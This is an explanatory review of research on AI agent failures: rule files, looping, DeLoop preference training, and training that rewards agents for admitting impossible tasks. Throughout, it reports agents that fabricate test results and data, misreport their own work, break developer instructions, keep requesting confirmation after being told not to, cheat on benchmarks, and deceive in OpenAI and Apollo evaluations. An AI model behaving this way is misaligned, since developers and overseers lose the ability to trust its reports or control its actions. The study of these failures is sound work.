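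The guidance in this comparison includes plans and routines as well as avoidance rules, so the figures don't show how much harm the avoidance rules did on their own. Some evidence suggests that avoidance rules aren't the most useful kind of guidance. When the researchers restricted Qwen3-Coder-Next to one kind throughout, plans worked best on the household tasks, and routines copied from successes worked best on the shopping tasks.

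The content of the guidance also matters. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, the success rate was 23% with no added guidance, 40% with correct procedural rules and 20% with incorrect ones. That is about five more successes with the correct rules and one fewer with the incorrect ones, and a difference of one task could easily be chance.

Checking the rules before storing them helped in one case and hurt in another. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, a design that relied on stored guidance improved from 38.7% to 46.0% on the shopping tasks. When the researchers gave the approved guidance to the agent that normally discards its rules, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a rule can pass the check and still be bad advice for the next task.

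Wang and colleagues suspect that a bad rule can lead an agent to derive the same rule again, even after someone has deleted the original. The rule shapes the agent's behaviour in a session, and the agent later derives the rule from the record of that session. Their evidence is a correlation, which might arise because both rules came from difficult tasks. Still, a prompt file to which developers add a line after every incident could go wrong in a similar way. Recording which failure prompted each rule would help developers judge later whether the rule still applies.

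### Guidance that helped one model and broke another

Shepard and Albrecht wrote rules from failures on a larger scale, for 12 software projects. Many developers keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, of instructions for any coding agent working on their project. Shepard and Albrecht had a model invent small bug-fixing tasks for each project, attempt each in a single reply, criticise the attempts and propose changes to the file. They repeated this up to five times per project, using ten invented bugs each time.

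The procedure added 104 lines. About half described a way of working, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it, and 30% pointed to particular files or functions. The remaining 24 lines set standards for the output, including the rule against fabricated test summaries. The model wrote this rule during tuning, when it had no tools and couldn't run tests, so any test output in its attempts had to be invented. Reporting real test results, as the rule requires, became possible only when a real agent used the file.

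Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, attempted 500 real bugs using guidance it had written itself. Averaged over four trials, it fixed 25.5% with no guidance, 28.3% with a generic guidance file and 33.0% with the refined one. It improved by finishing more often. With the refined file, it produced a patch that the benchmark could evaluate for 56.2% of the bugs, up from 41.7%, while the share of those patches that worked stayed at about 59%. The benefit is substantial, but most of it may come from directions to the right file. The fix rate also doesn't measure whether the agent fabricated fewer test results.

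The refined guidance also needed enough steps to help. In a single trial with a limit of 50 steps, it did worse than the generic file (23.4% against 29.8%), apparently because the agent used so many steps reproducing and tracing the bug that it had too few left to fix it. In any long task, a rule that requires a check at every stage likewise leaves fewer steps for the rest of the work.

Shepard and Albrecht then gave Qwen's file to Nemotron, a model of similar size from NVIDIA. Nemotron fixed 28.4% of the bugs with no guidance, 27.0% with refined guidance that it had written itself, and 13.2% with Qwen's refined guidance. This was a single trial, but Nemotron fixed 69 fewer bugs with Qwen's file than with its own, a difference too large to dismiss as noise.

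Qwen's detailed instructions made Qwen more productive, but Nemotron responded to them by describing what it would do instead of doing it. Nemotron produced 71% more replies that contained no command than it did with its own guidance. It stalled by repeating a command on 172 tasks, up from 41. When the agent failed to finish, the harness asked for a patch in a single reply. This happened 324 times, up from 3, and none of those patches fixed the bug.

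A milder version of the problem appeared with the generic file, which contained an instruction to keep the first patch minimal. Nemotron followed this literally, and in one case it imported a function that the fix required but never used it.

These results qualify a more optimistic finding by Song and colleagues, who found that instructions with a large effect on one Gemma model usually had a large effect on the other. Those two models belong to the same family. A developer who switches to another company's model should test the old rules again and include a run with no rules, because Nemotron performed best without any.

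### Why a rule weakens during a session

One suspected reason is the growing distance between the rule and the latest text. At step 3, the rule about failed downloads makes up a good part of what the model reads, but by step 60 a long record of commands and errors follows it. The evidence for a gradual decline is somewhat old and indirect. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in the system prompt and had them manage a simulated share portfolio. The agents then received emails and news articles that contained pressure toward a conflicting goal but no order to change course.

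The drift score is how much less of its budget an agent invested in line with its goal under pressure than without it. A score of 0.2 means a fall of 20 percentage points. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, the pressure was to cut emissions, and the prompt stated the goal without special emphasis. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

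Arike and colleagues favour an explanation that may still hold when their figures are out of date. They found signs that agents become more inclined to continue the patterns in their context as it grows. If that is right, fourteen identical requests in the history would weaken a rule against repetition, because they amount to fourteen examples of breaking it, and the rule would be weakest once thrashing is well under way.

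Arike and colleagues kept applying pressure as the session grew longer, so the effects of distance from the rule and of a competing objective are hard to separate in their main results. A competing objective can be enough by itself to make a rule fail. When Prasad and colleagues put the rule and a conflicting objective in the same prompt, the agent usually followed the objective. Rodríguez and colleagues tested a banking agent with several rules that left it no honest reply, and it invented technical faults.

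### Broken instructions in everyday use

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model searched the sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to the agent, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

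The most common problem was that agents broke an explicit instruction from the developer, which happened in 38% of episodes. They kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or marked tasks as done without waiting for the required approval, sometimes after repeated complaints. In 23% of episodes, the agent reported inaccurately on its own work, for example by claiming that tests had passed. In over a quarter of those, the agent had also broken an instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't. This is a problem for any rule of the form "tell me what you tried", because the agent's reply may be as unreliable as its work.

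The rate of problems per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken instructions and inaccurate reports declined more slowly than other problems, so their share grew, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses became less prominent. The evidence is stronger for broken instructions, whose share rose significantly in both code editors and command-line tools. The rise in the share of inaccurate reports was significant only when Tang and colleagues combined data from both kinds of tool.

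Their explanation is that training rewards working code, which tests can check, more than obedience and honest reporting. This seems plausible, but the developers, tasks and tools also changed over this period, and someone who trusts an agent with longer jobs may give it more instructions that it could break. The study counts complaints but not the instructions that agents followed, so it can't show how often agents comply.

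Tang and colleagues also classified the causes. They attributed 36.5% of episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.3% to loss of earlier context. The cause was unclear in 27%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that compaction is a minor reason for broken rules.

I would not take them entirely at face value, because a chat log records what the developer wrote but not what was still in the model's context window forty steps later.

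If compaction had removed an instruction, the log would look as though the agent had received the instruction and ignored it. The labels for causes are also among the study's least reliable, matching the experts' judgement 72% of the time.

A rule may work better if it also tells the model what to do instead. "Do not repeat a failed request" still allows the model to invent the data or give up. The case for naming an alternative rests mostly on this kind of reasoning, not on a measured comparison of the same rule with and without one. Wang and colleagues attach a correction to each "Do NOT" rule in their example, which seems wise, but their results don't isolate the correction's effect.

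### Reminders at the moment of failure

A developer can avoid some of these problems by delivering the rule when the agent needs it. The harness, or a second model that watches the session, detects the failure and adds a message at the end of the context. After two identical errors from the archive, the message might be "this request has failed twice with the same error; check the project files for another source". The message is recent and specific, and compaction has not yet removed it.

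Developers already correct agents by hand. In 91% of the episodes where Tang and colleagues could see a resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, while in 3% it corrected itself unprompted. Part of this gap comes from the method, since an agent that notices its own mistake before anyone complains usually leaves no episode to count. A resolution was visible in only 9% of all episodes, so these figures don't show that objecting usually works.

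A well-timed reminder can still fail if it relies on the agent to judge itself. Prasad and colleagues asked their agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid, with a short justification, when logging it. In small preliminary tests on other data, an instruction to log experiments had eliminated cheating. On BaitBench, agents cheated in 40 of 71 runs with the added reflection and 35 of 63 without it, or about 56% in both cases.

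An outside detector avoids that weakness, but it has to recognise the failure, which is easier for exact loops than for invented data. A model watching for problems in general may miss most of them, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when Zhao and colleagues asked it to recognise lock-in.

Surrender happens only when the agent ends the session, so it is easy to check for at that point. The harness can hold back the final message once and ask whether the agent has tried every source in the README. If the password is in one of them, the agent gets another chance to find it. If the agent was right to stop, the question adds a few steps, as long as the harness accepts the same answer the second time.

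## Training an agent not to repeat itself

A reminder or a blocked call doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent is just as likely to repeat itself the next time it gets stuck. Training can make it less likely to do so. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test of a fix for one named failure. The team, from Google and three universities, trained models to stop looping. On their main benchmark, the share of sessions containing a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%.

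The trained agent also finished in about a third as many steps. That could mean it wasted fewer steps, or that it learned to stop early. (Loops are also only the narrowest form of thrashing, and repairing the wrong problem wastes more steps.)

### Earlier training on failed sessions

Developers who fine-tune agents have often discarded failed trajectories. *Trial and Error* (2024) instead pairs each failed trajectory with an expert's trajectory on the same task and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the expert's.

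The drawback is that every action in the failed session counts as a bad example. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (2025) argues that this discards useful actions. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this with a manual check of 20 trajectories, in which at most 24% of the steps in unresolved sessions were mistakes. Its method therefore uses a second model to mark which steps are worth learning from. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) instead relabels the whole session, since a session that failed at one goal may correctly demonstrate another.

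Earlier work had also used preference pairs against repetition, but in a model's prose. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes collecting answers in which a model kept repeating the same passage, and training the model to prefer answers without the repeats. An agent's loops need a different test, because repeating a call can be a sensible retry.

### What counts as a loop

Chen and colleagues compare each step with every earlier step in the session. A step is a looping action if both the tool call and the observation match an earlier step:

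s_t = 1 if (κ(a_t), o_t) = (κ(a_i), o_i) for some i < t, and 0 otherwise

Here a_t is the call at step t, o_t is the observation it returns, and κ removes differences in spacing and argument order. The observations must match exactly. The loop rate is the share of sessions with at least one looping action.

*DeLoop* counts any call that is repeated even once, however far apart the two calls are. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* counted only cases where an agent made the same call on at least three consecutive turns, and found them in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. *DeLoop*'s broader definition is bound to give higher percentages.

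In the temperature case, if all fourteen requests return the same error, thirteen of them count as looping actions. If the server recovers and the fourteenth request returns data, that request doesn't count. But a reasonable retry after an hour does count if the server is still down, because the definition depends on the retry's result, which the agent couldn't have known in advance. This probably matters less on the main benchmark, CodeGym, which turns static coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls.

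The harness in the main experiments compacts the history whenever it passes 4,096 tokens, a very tight limit. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0% of sessions with its full history and in 57.3% with compaction. To find out why, the researchers tested the model on two copies of each of 300 histories, one intact and one with the record of the latest completed call deleted. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

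Missing records only partly explain why agents repeat calls. Under compaction, 25.2% of sessions repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context.

Other work links compaction to repetition. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) restarted an agent from the same state at 590 compaction points, with and without the new summary. With the summary, the agent made more calls that failed or repeated earlier ones. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports extra steps after compaction for agents built on GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, which suggests the problem isn't confined to small models. Min and colleagues responded by changing only the instructions for writing summaries, whereas *DeLoop* changes only the agent.

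### Turning a loop into a preference pair

In one practice task, the agent must count clusters of online servers on a grid. It has one tool that finds an unvisited server and another that marks a server as visited. In one session, Qwen3-8B searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at that position. The model repeated the search twice and got the same server because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It did mark the server later, and the search could then move on.

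The method turns this into training data without anyone saying what the agent should have done:

1. A program finds a looping action, here a repeated search, which becomes the rejected action.
2. It looks further along the same session for the first action that is neither a looping action nor the same call. This becomes the chosen action, here the call that marks the server.
3. It attaches both actions to the history just before the looping action, so the model learns what to prefer at the moment it went wrong.

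If the agent never breaks out of the loop, there is no pair. The procedure doesn't depend on whether the session succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B came from failed sessions.

That makes the pairs easy to produce, but nothing checks that the chosen action was right. The agent took that action later, when it may have known more. In another pair, the rejected action is a repeated search for unvisited land, and the chosen action is `Done(answer=1)`, which submits a final answer and ends the session. A pair like this favours finishing when the agent is stuck, whether or not the answer is correct.

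### The DPO loss

For each pair, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

- x is the history before the looping action.
- y⁺ is the chosen action and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to action y after history x. The θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the original model.
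- β controls how far the model has to move before the loss levels off. A smaller value allows larger changes. *DeLoop* uses 0.05.
- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Before training, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. In one logged run, training lowered the average log-probability of the chosen actions by 7.1, from −44.0 to −51.1, and that of the looping actions by 92.0, from −40.6 to −132.6. The difference between these drops is 84.9, and multiplying it by β gives about 4.2. Since σ(4.2) is about 0.986, the loss for an average pair after training is about 0.014.

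Training made both the chosen actions and the looping actions less probable. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, and training widened that gap almost entirely by lowering the probability of the looping actions. The lost probability went to actions in neither group.

### Fewer loops, and sometimes more solved tasks

Chen and colleagues trained several models, each on pairs from its own sessions, and tested them on CodeGym tasks held back from training.

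| Model, with compaction | Loop rate | Steps per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.67 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 19.2 → 15.0 | 49.7% → 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.5 → 5.7 | 17.8% → 19.4% |

Every model looped less and took fewer steps. The success rates of the 14B and 32B models rose by about 7 points, recovering most of the 9 points lost to compaction. Qwen3-8B became much cheaper to run but hardly better at the tasks, and its success rate stayed below the 31.7% it had reached with its full history and no training.

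Before training, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping sessions and 68% of the others. If loops had caused that whole difference, removing most of them should have raised success by about 9 points, but it rose by only 0.8. For this model, loops seem to have been mostly a sign that the task was too hard. The same rough calculation for Qwen3-14B predicts a gain of about 7 points, and the model gained 7.2. The match may be luck, or a stronger model may more often make good use of the steps it saves.

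### Which part of the training matters

The researchers also varied the training of Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Loop rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| DPO on loop pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% |
| Imitating only the chosen actions | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| GRPO, penalty for each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% |
| GRPO, one loop score for the whole session | 47.3% | 25.3% |

Imitation alone leaves most of the loops, so the model needs the rejected action too. The chosen action must also suit the situation, since learning only to avoid the rejected action is evidently much less effective. When the researchers kept the rejected actions but replaced each chosen action with a random one from the same history, 41.9% of sessions still looped. When they instead used the chosen action from a different pair, which was plausible but belonged to another situation, 36.1% did.

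Another control tested whether preference training on any pairs from the agent's own sessions would reduce looping. On a separate set of 128 tasks, the untrained model looped 66.1% of the time. Training on random pairs lowered the rate to 54.8% after one pass through the data, but after nine passes it was 69.5%, slightly worse than no training. The same total amount of training on about a thousand genuine loop pairs lowered it to 9.4%, so longer training helped only when the pairs targeted looping.

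### Penalising repeats in reinforcement learning

The two GRPO rows support the earlier point that a penalty works best when it is applied to the step at fault. The per-step penalty did nearly as well as DPO and doesn't need a chosen action, but it requires the agent to run new sessions throughout training.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, build a penalty for repeats into a broader reward for using fewer tool calls. The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and falls as this cost rises:

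cost = (calls + repeated calls) / reference budget + share of required evidence not found

The reference budget is an estimate, fixed before training, of how many calls the task needs. Suppose the budget is four and the agent makes six calls, two of which repeat earlier ones. Repeated calls count twice, so the total is eight, and dividing by the budget gives a penalty of 2. If the agent also misses half of the evidence, the penalty rises to 2.5. The penalty includes missed evidence because the easiest way to avoid repeated calls is to make no calls.

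This happened when Ye and colleagues compared their method with OTC-PO, which measures efficiency against the shortest correct session in each GRPO group. That standard becomes stricter as sessions get shorter. With a 27-billion-parameter model, OTC-PO's agent made only 0.01 calls per session by the end. GRPO can then do little to correct the agent, because sessions with no calls all receive the same penalty. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns about strong tool penalties early in training, before the model has learned when tools help.

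*CARE-PO* avoided the collapse by keeping the budget fixed and adding a known successful trajectory to every group. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools, the 9-billion-parameter model in its low-effort setting made 3.42 calls per question instead of 8.26, with almost the same success rate (39.8% against 40.2%). A judge model classified 58% of the removed calls as repeats and 21% as necessary. The side effects were milder but still noticeable. The same model lost accuracy on all four sets of shorter questions outside the training data, falling from 75.8% to 63.2% on one of them. The 4B and 27B versions showed no significant loss, so a developer would have to measure the effect for each model.

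### Ledgers, reminders and blockers

Training would be unnecessary if a better summary or a stricter harness did the same job. For Qwen3-8B, none of the alternatives did.

An action ledger is a list of the actions already tried, which the harness keeps in the summary to remind the agent what it has done. Sessions looped more often with a ledger (62.7%) than with the ordinary summary (57.3%). The rate was 52.0% with a trace of every executed call and 54.0% with a summary that included explicit warnings about past actions.

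The untrained model made poor use of the information in the ledger, and training improved this. DeLoop-Mix, a version of the model trained on a wider mix of pairs, looped in only 11.3% of sessions with the ledger, and its success rate in those sessions was 29.0% instead of 23.3%.

Reminders sent when the agent was stuck did no better. The harness sent one whenever a detector found that Qwen3-8B was stuck, but 58.7% of sessions still contained a loop. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that operates a computer from screenshots. After a written loop warning, it repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. These results suggest that the reminders recommended for stuck agents often don't work, at least with smaller models.

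A blocker goes further by preventing repeated calls from running, as in the *ToolMATH* harness. The one in *DeLoop* returns the earlier result with a warning. It cut the share of sessions with an executed loop to 5.7%, about the same as training. But the agent still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It also took nearly as many steps and used slightly more tokens. After training, the agent proposed repeated calls in only 13.6% of tasks, an improvement over the blocker that doesn't show up when only executed calls are counted.

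Lee and Choi found a better way to use the harness. When their agent gets stuck, the harness asks the same model for four actions, removes those that would continue the loop, and lets the model choose from the rest. In nearly half of the looping situations they examined, all four suggestions were different, so the model often had an alternative available but hadn't picked it.

On its own, this loop control led some looping agents to claim prematurely that the task was done. A second rule therefore lets the agent finish only if every sampled action agrees. With both controls, success on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 35.3% to 38.8%, compared with 37.0% for written loop warnings. The gain is modest, but it fits the lesson from the preference pairs that an agent in a loop needs something else to do.

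### Does the agent just stop sooner?

*DeLoop* also reports a move from looping to finishing. Chen and colleagues froze 250 sessions just before a looping action and recorded what each model would do next.

| Next action | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| The looping action | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| The recorded loop-breaking action | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Submit an answer and end | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| Some other action | 45.2% | 33.2% |
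| Unreadable output | 14.8% | 17.6% |

The trained model was far more likely to finish, but no more likely to take the action that had originally broken the loop. Looping actions fell by 9.6 points while final answers rose by 20.4, so final answers must also have replaced some actions that weren't loops. GRPO with a per-step penalty had the same effect, with 26.0% final answers, so the preference pairs can't be the only cause.

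A short mathematical result in the paper explains the temptation. Suppose that after compaction, every working action has at least a 20% chance of being a repeat, given what the agent can see. Ten such actions will then produce at least two repeats on average. An agent that must average no more than half a repeat per task can therefore take at most 2.5 working actions. In general, if the chance of a repeat is at least δ and the permitted average is ε, the agent can take at most ε/δ working actions on average. The proof simply adds up the chances. Chen and colleagues call this the activity ceiling. (Working actions exclude submitting an answer and a basic call for observing the task.)

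An agent can get past the ceiling by distinguishing new actions from old ones more accurately, which lowers δ. Otherwise, it can reduce looping only by doing less.

An agent can loop less and still solve fewer tasks. When Qwen3-8B was trained with too high a learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each update, it looped in 0.7% of sessions, the lowest rate in the study. But it took only 1.6 steps per task and solved 19.3% of tasks, down from 25.1% without training.

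Chen and colleagues reply that the standard version of *DeLoop* reduces looping as well as shortening sessions. Among the steps that agents reached, looping actions became rarer at every point in the session, falling from 22.3% to 4.1% at steps 5 to 9 and from 32.8% to 7.0% at steps 10 to 14. Agents also looped less when sessions of similar length were compared.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because an agent that submitted an answer whenever it was about to loop would also take fewer looping actions at each step, even if it had learned no other way to avoid looping.

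The paper's comparison of accuracy is more convincing. On 164 of the 300 test tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. Both agents solved 30.1% of their sessions on those tasks, but the trained agent averaged 2.7 steps and the untrained agent 13.0. The extra ten steps apparently didn't raise the success rate, though the statistical uncertainty allows for a loss or gain of about 6 points. Stopping at a loop can lower the success rate. When the harness simply ended each session in which its detector fired, success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. *DeLoop* avoided that loss, and the larger models solved more tasks in fewer steps, which is hard to explain if they had only learned to quit.

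Still, about 70% of the quick answers were wrong. CodeGym scores only the answer, so an agent that guesses scores no worse than one that admits it is stuck. For the person waiting for a temperature trend, a wrong figure after three steps may be worse than fourteen useless requests. It would take separate training to find out whether an agent can learn to persist when doing so would help.

The trained agent also retried less often when a retry made sense. At 80 points where an earlier repeat of the call had returned something new, the untrained model repeated the call 51.7% of the time and the trained model 36.1%. The trained model still repeated calls more often in these cases than in true loops, where its rate was 8.3%, down from 16.5% before training. But an agent waiting for a server to restart could stop checking too soon.

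### Loops on other tasks

Most of the tests on other tasks use DeLoop-Mix, which was trained on the 8,000 pairs from CodeGym plus 4,635 from three other sources: the household simulator ALFWorld, the same games run in the Open-AgentRL harness, and the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. Results on ALFWorld and Open-AgentRL therefore show that the fix carries over to new games in environments used for training. AppWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) and BrowseComp-Plus (web research) contributed no pairs, so they are stricter tests of whether it carries over.

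| Test | Pairs from this environment? | Training | Loop rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Yes | Mix | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | Yes | Mix | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | No | Mix | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | No | Mix | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | No | Mix | 22.4% → 1.2% | About the same |
| BrowseComp-Plus | No | CodeGym only | 22.4% → 6.4% | Not compared here |
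| ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B | No | CodeGym only | 64.9% → 54.5% | 33.6% → 42.5% |

All rows except the last are for Qwen3-8B. The first four environments use their own loop detectors, so the change within each row is more informative than the difference in levels between rows.

The BrowseComp-Plus result with CodeGym pairs alone is the clearest evidence of transfer. After training on coding puzzles, the model looped much less when searching for information with different tools in a different harness. Training on CodeGym pairs alone also cut unproductive duplicate calls on Terminal-Bench from 16.6 to 6.9 per task.

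Looping less didn't reliably help the agent solve more tasks. On AppWorld and ScienceWorld, the trained agent looped less but solved slightly fewer tasks. The untrained model was so weak on both that these results are weak evidence of how the training would affect a capable agent, but they show no benefit.

Chen and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, training Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments and testing it on CodeGym. Its loop rate barely changed, from 57.3% to 55.3%, and it took as many steps as before. But its success rate rose from 25.1% to 31.3%, higher than with any mixture that included CodeGym pairs. This suggests that much of DeLoop-Mix's gain on CodeGym, where it reached 30.3%, came from some effect of the additional pairs other than reducing loops.

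Training on another model's pairs can also reduce looping without raising the success rate. After training on pairs from Qwen3-8B's sessions, Qwen3-14B looped in only 9.3% of its own sessions, fewer than after training on its own pairs. But its success rate was 44.3%, slightly below the untrained 45.1%, whereas training on its own pairs had raised it to 52.3%.

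## Training an agent to report failure instead of inventing results

*DeLoop* built its training pairs with a program that compared each step of a session with the steps before it. That comparison doesn't reveal fabrication. To tell whether a reported warming trend is real, for example, a grader has to check what the server returned, which file the agent fitted the trend line to, and where that file came from.

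In the temperature case, a script can look up each of the 1,200 values in the server's replies. Claims made in words are harder to check. If the agent reports that it compared the trend with two neighbouring stations and found nothing unusual, the grader has to search the session for that comparison and decide whether what it finds counts as one. A grader that reads only the final report can't make these checks, so it rewards an invented trend as much as a real one, as in the earlier GRPO example.

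### When honesty pays

Suppose the archive and the mirror are both down, so the agent can either admit failure or make up the records. The trainer gives 1 point for a success and 0 for an admitted failure. (All the scores in this example are made up.) A fabrication that the grader misses looks like a success and also earns 1 point, while one that it catches costs p points. If the grader catches a share d of fabrications, the average score for fabricating is:

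(1 − d) × 1 − d × p = 1 − d(1 + p)

Honesty pays when this average is below 0, the score for admitting failure:

d > 1 / (1 + p)

With a penalty of 1 point for a caught fabrication, the grader has to catch more than half of fabrications for admitting failure to score better on average. With no penalty, fabricating never scores worse than admitting failure, however good the grader is.

The trainer can also give partial credit, c, for admitting failure. Fabrication then has to beat c instead of 0, so the threshold falls:

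d > (1 − c) / (1 + p)

The table gives the share of fabrications that the grader has to exceed for honesty to pay.

| Penalty when caught | No credit for admitting failure | Credit of 0.2 | Credit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Honesty never pays | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |

Both adjustments have drawbacks. Partial credit for admitting failure also rewards an agent for giving up early. Suppose success earns 1 point, and the agent doesn't yet know whether another source exists. A search has a 20% chance of finding one, but its extra steps deduct 0.12 points. Without partial credit, searching averages 0.08 points, which is better than the 0 points for quitting. With a credit of 0.5, an agent that searches and admits failure if it finds nothing averages 0.48 points, while an agent that quits at once gets 0.50.

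A heavy penalty causes problems if the grader sometimes flags honest agents. With a penalty of 9, the grader needs to catch only a little over 10% of fabrications. But if it also wrongly flags 5% of genuine successes, a genuine success is worth only 0.5 points on average. The grader might well flag the agent that interpolated four missing months and said so.

### Tasks made impossible on purpose

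A trainer can avoid most of the difficulty of detecting invented results by making the task impossible beforehand. If the trainer has switched off both servers and no other copy of the records exists, any trend the agent reports as measured must be invented, so the grader doesn't have to trace the numbers.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company trained gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the agent couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the web browser or another tool, or made it return error codes. A third group left out something the request depended on, such as the image the user was asking about. OpenAI chose these settings because its earlier reasoning models had been especially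 deceptive in them.

Tasks sabotaged to be impossible can also make an agent more honest on ordinary tasks, provided it can't tell them apart. Suppose a fabricated result earns 1 point if the grader misses it and loses 1 point if the grader catches it. If the grader catches only 20% of fabrications on ordinary tasks, fabricating there gains an average of 0.6 points. Now suppose that 40% of the sessions in which the agent gets stuck are sabotaged, and that the grader catches every fabrication in those. The overall detection rate rises to 52%, just above the 50% at which fabricating stops gaining points on average. But if the agent learns to recognise sabotage, it can be honest in those sessions and keep fabricating in the rest.

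OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers, browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The improvement is large on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. It is smallest on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions, created outside OpenAI, that a model should decline to answer. The model still missed nearly half of those cases. The comparison also isn't a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI didn't publish results for a GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks.

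Conversations representative of real traffic provide better evidence that the effect extends to ordinary use. A second model, acting as a monitor, read the models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write before they answer) and flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. The drop is smaller than on the dedicated tests, but these conversations weren't designed around a broken tool. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, though that share may be lower in real traffic, where deception is rarer.

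In at least one outside test, however, GPT-5 reported false values more often than o3. Apollo Research, in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, gave the models a goal in the system prompt and recorded whether they reported a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs and o3 in none. With a more strongly worded goal, the rates were 21% and 1%. o3 was more deceptive on Apollo's other tests and on average, so GPT-5 was not worse overall. But in this test, GPT-5's reasoning typically gave priority to the goal in its prompt. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not help much when the model can answer honestly but doing so conflicts with its goal.

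### Preference pairs against invented tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried DPO on a simpler kind of fabrication. A model that has no tools and is asked for the current time in a village may invent a function called `get_current_time` and its reply. Their test contains requests based on 296 tools, none of which the model has. In one half of the test, the model has no tools, and in the other it has a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is always to say that the necessary tool is missing, and another model judges whether the answer does so.

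Yin and colleagues first showed that ordinary training can make the problem worse. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on tool-use tasks. One version reasoned in writing before each call, and the other called tools directly. They then tried to repair the reasoning version, once with a prompt rule and once with direct preference optimization (DPO).

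| Version of the model | Fabrication, no tool | Fabrication or misuse, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After, calling tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After, reasoning first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version with prompt rule | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version with DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

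The usual benchmarks would not have shown the damage. The reasoning version followed instructions nearly as well as the original, and its score on a separate test of tool calling rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Training on mathematics problems without tools also increased fabrication, so the cause isn't simply a habit of calling tools.

The DPO data had two kinds of preference pair. When the tool was missing, the preferred answer said so, and the rejected answer contained a made-up tool and output. When the tool was available, the preferred answer used it, and the rejected answer gave an excuse instead. Yin and colleagues included the second kind to keep the model from becoming passive.

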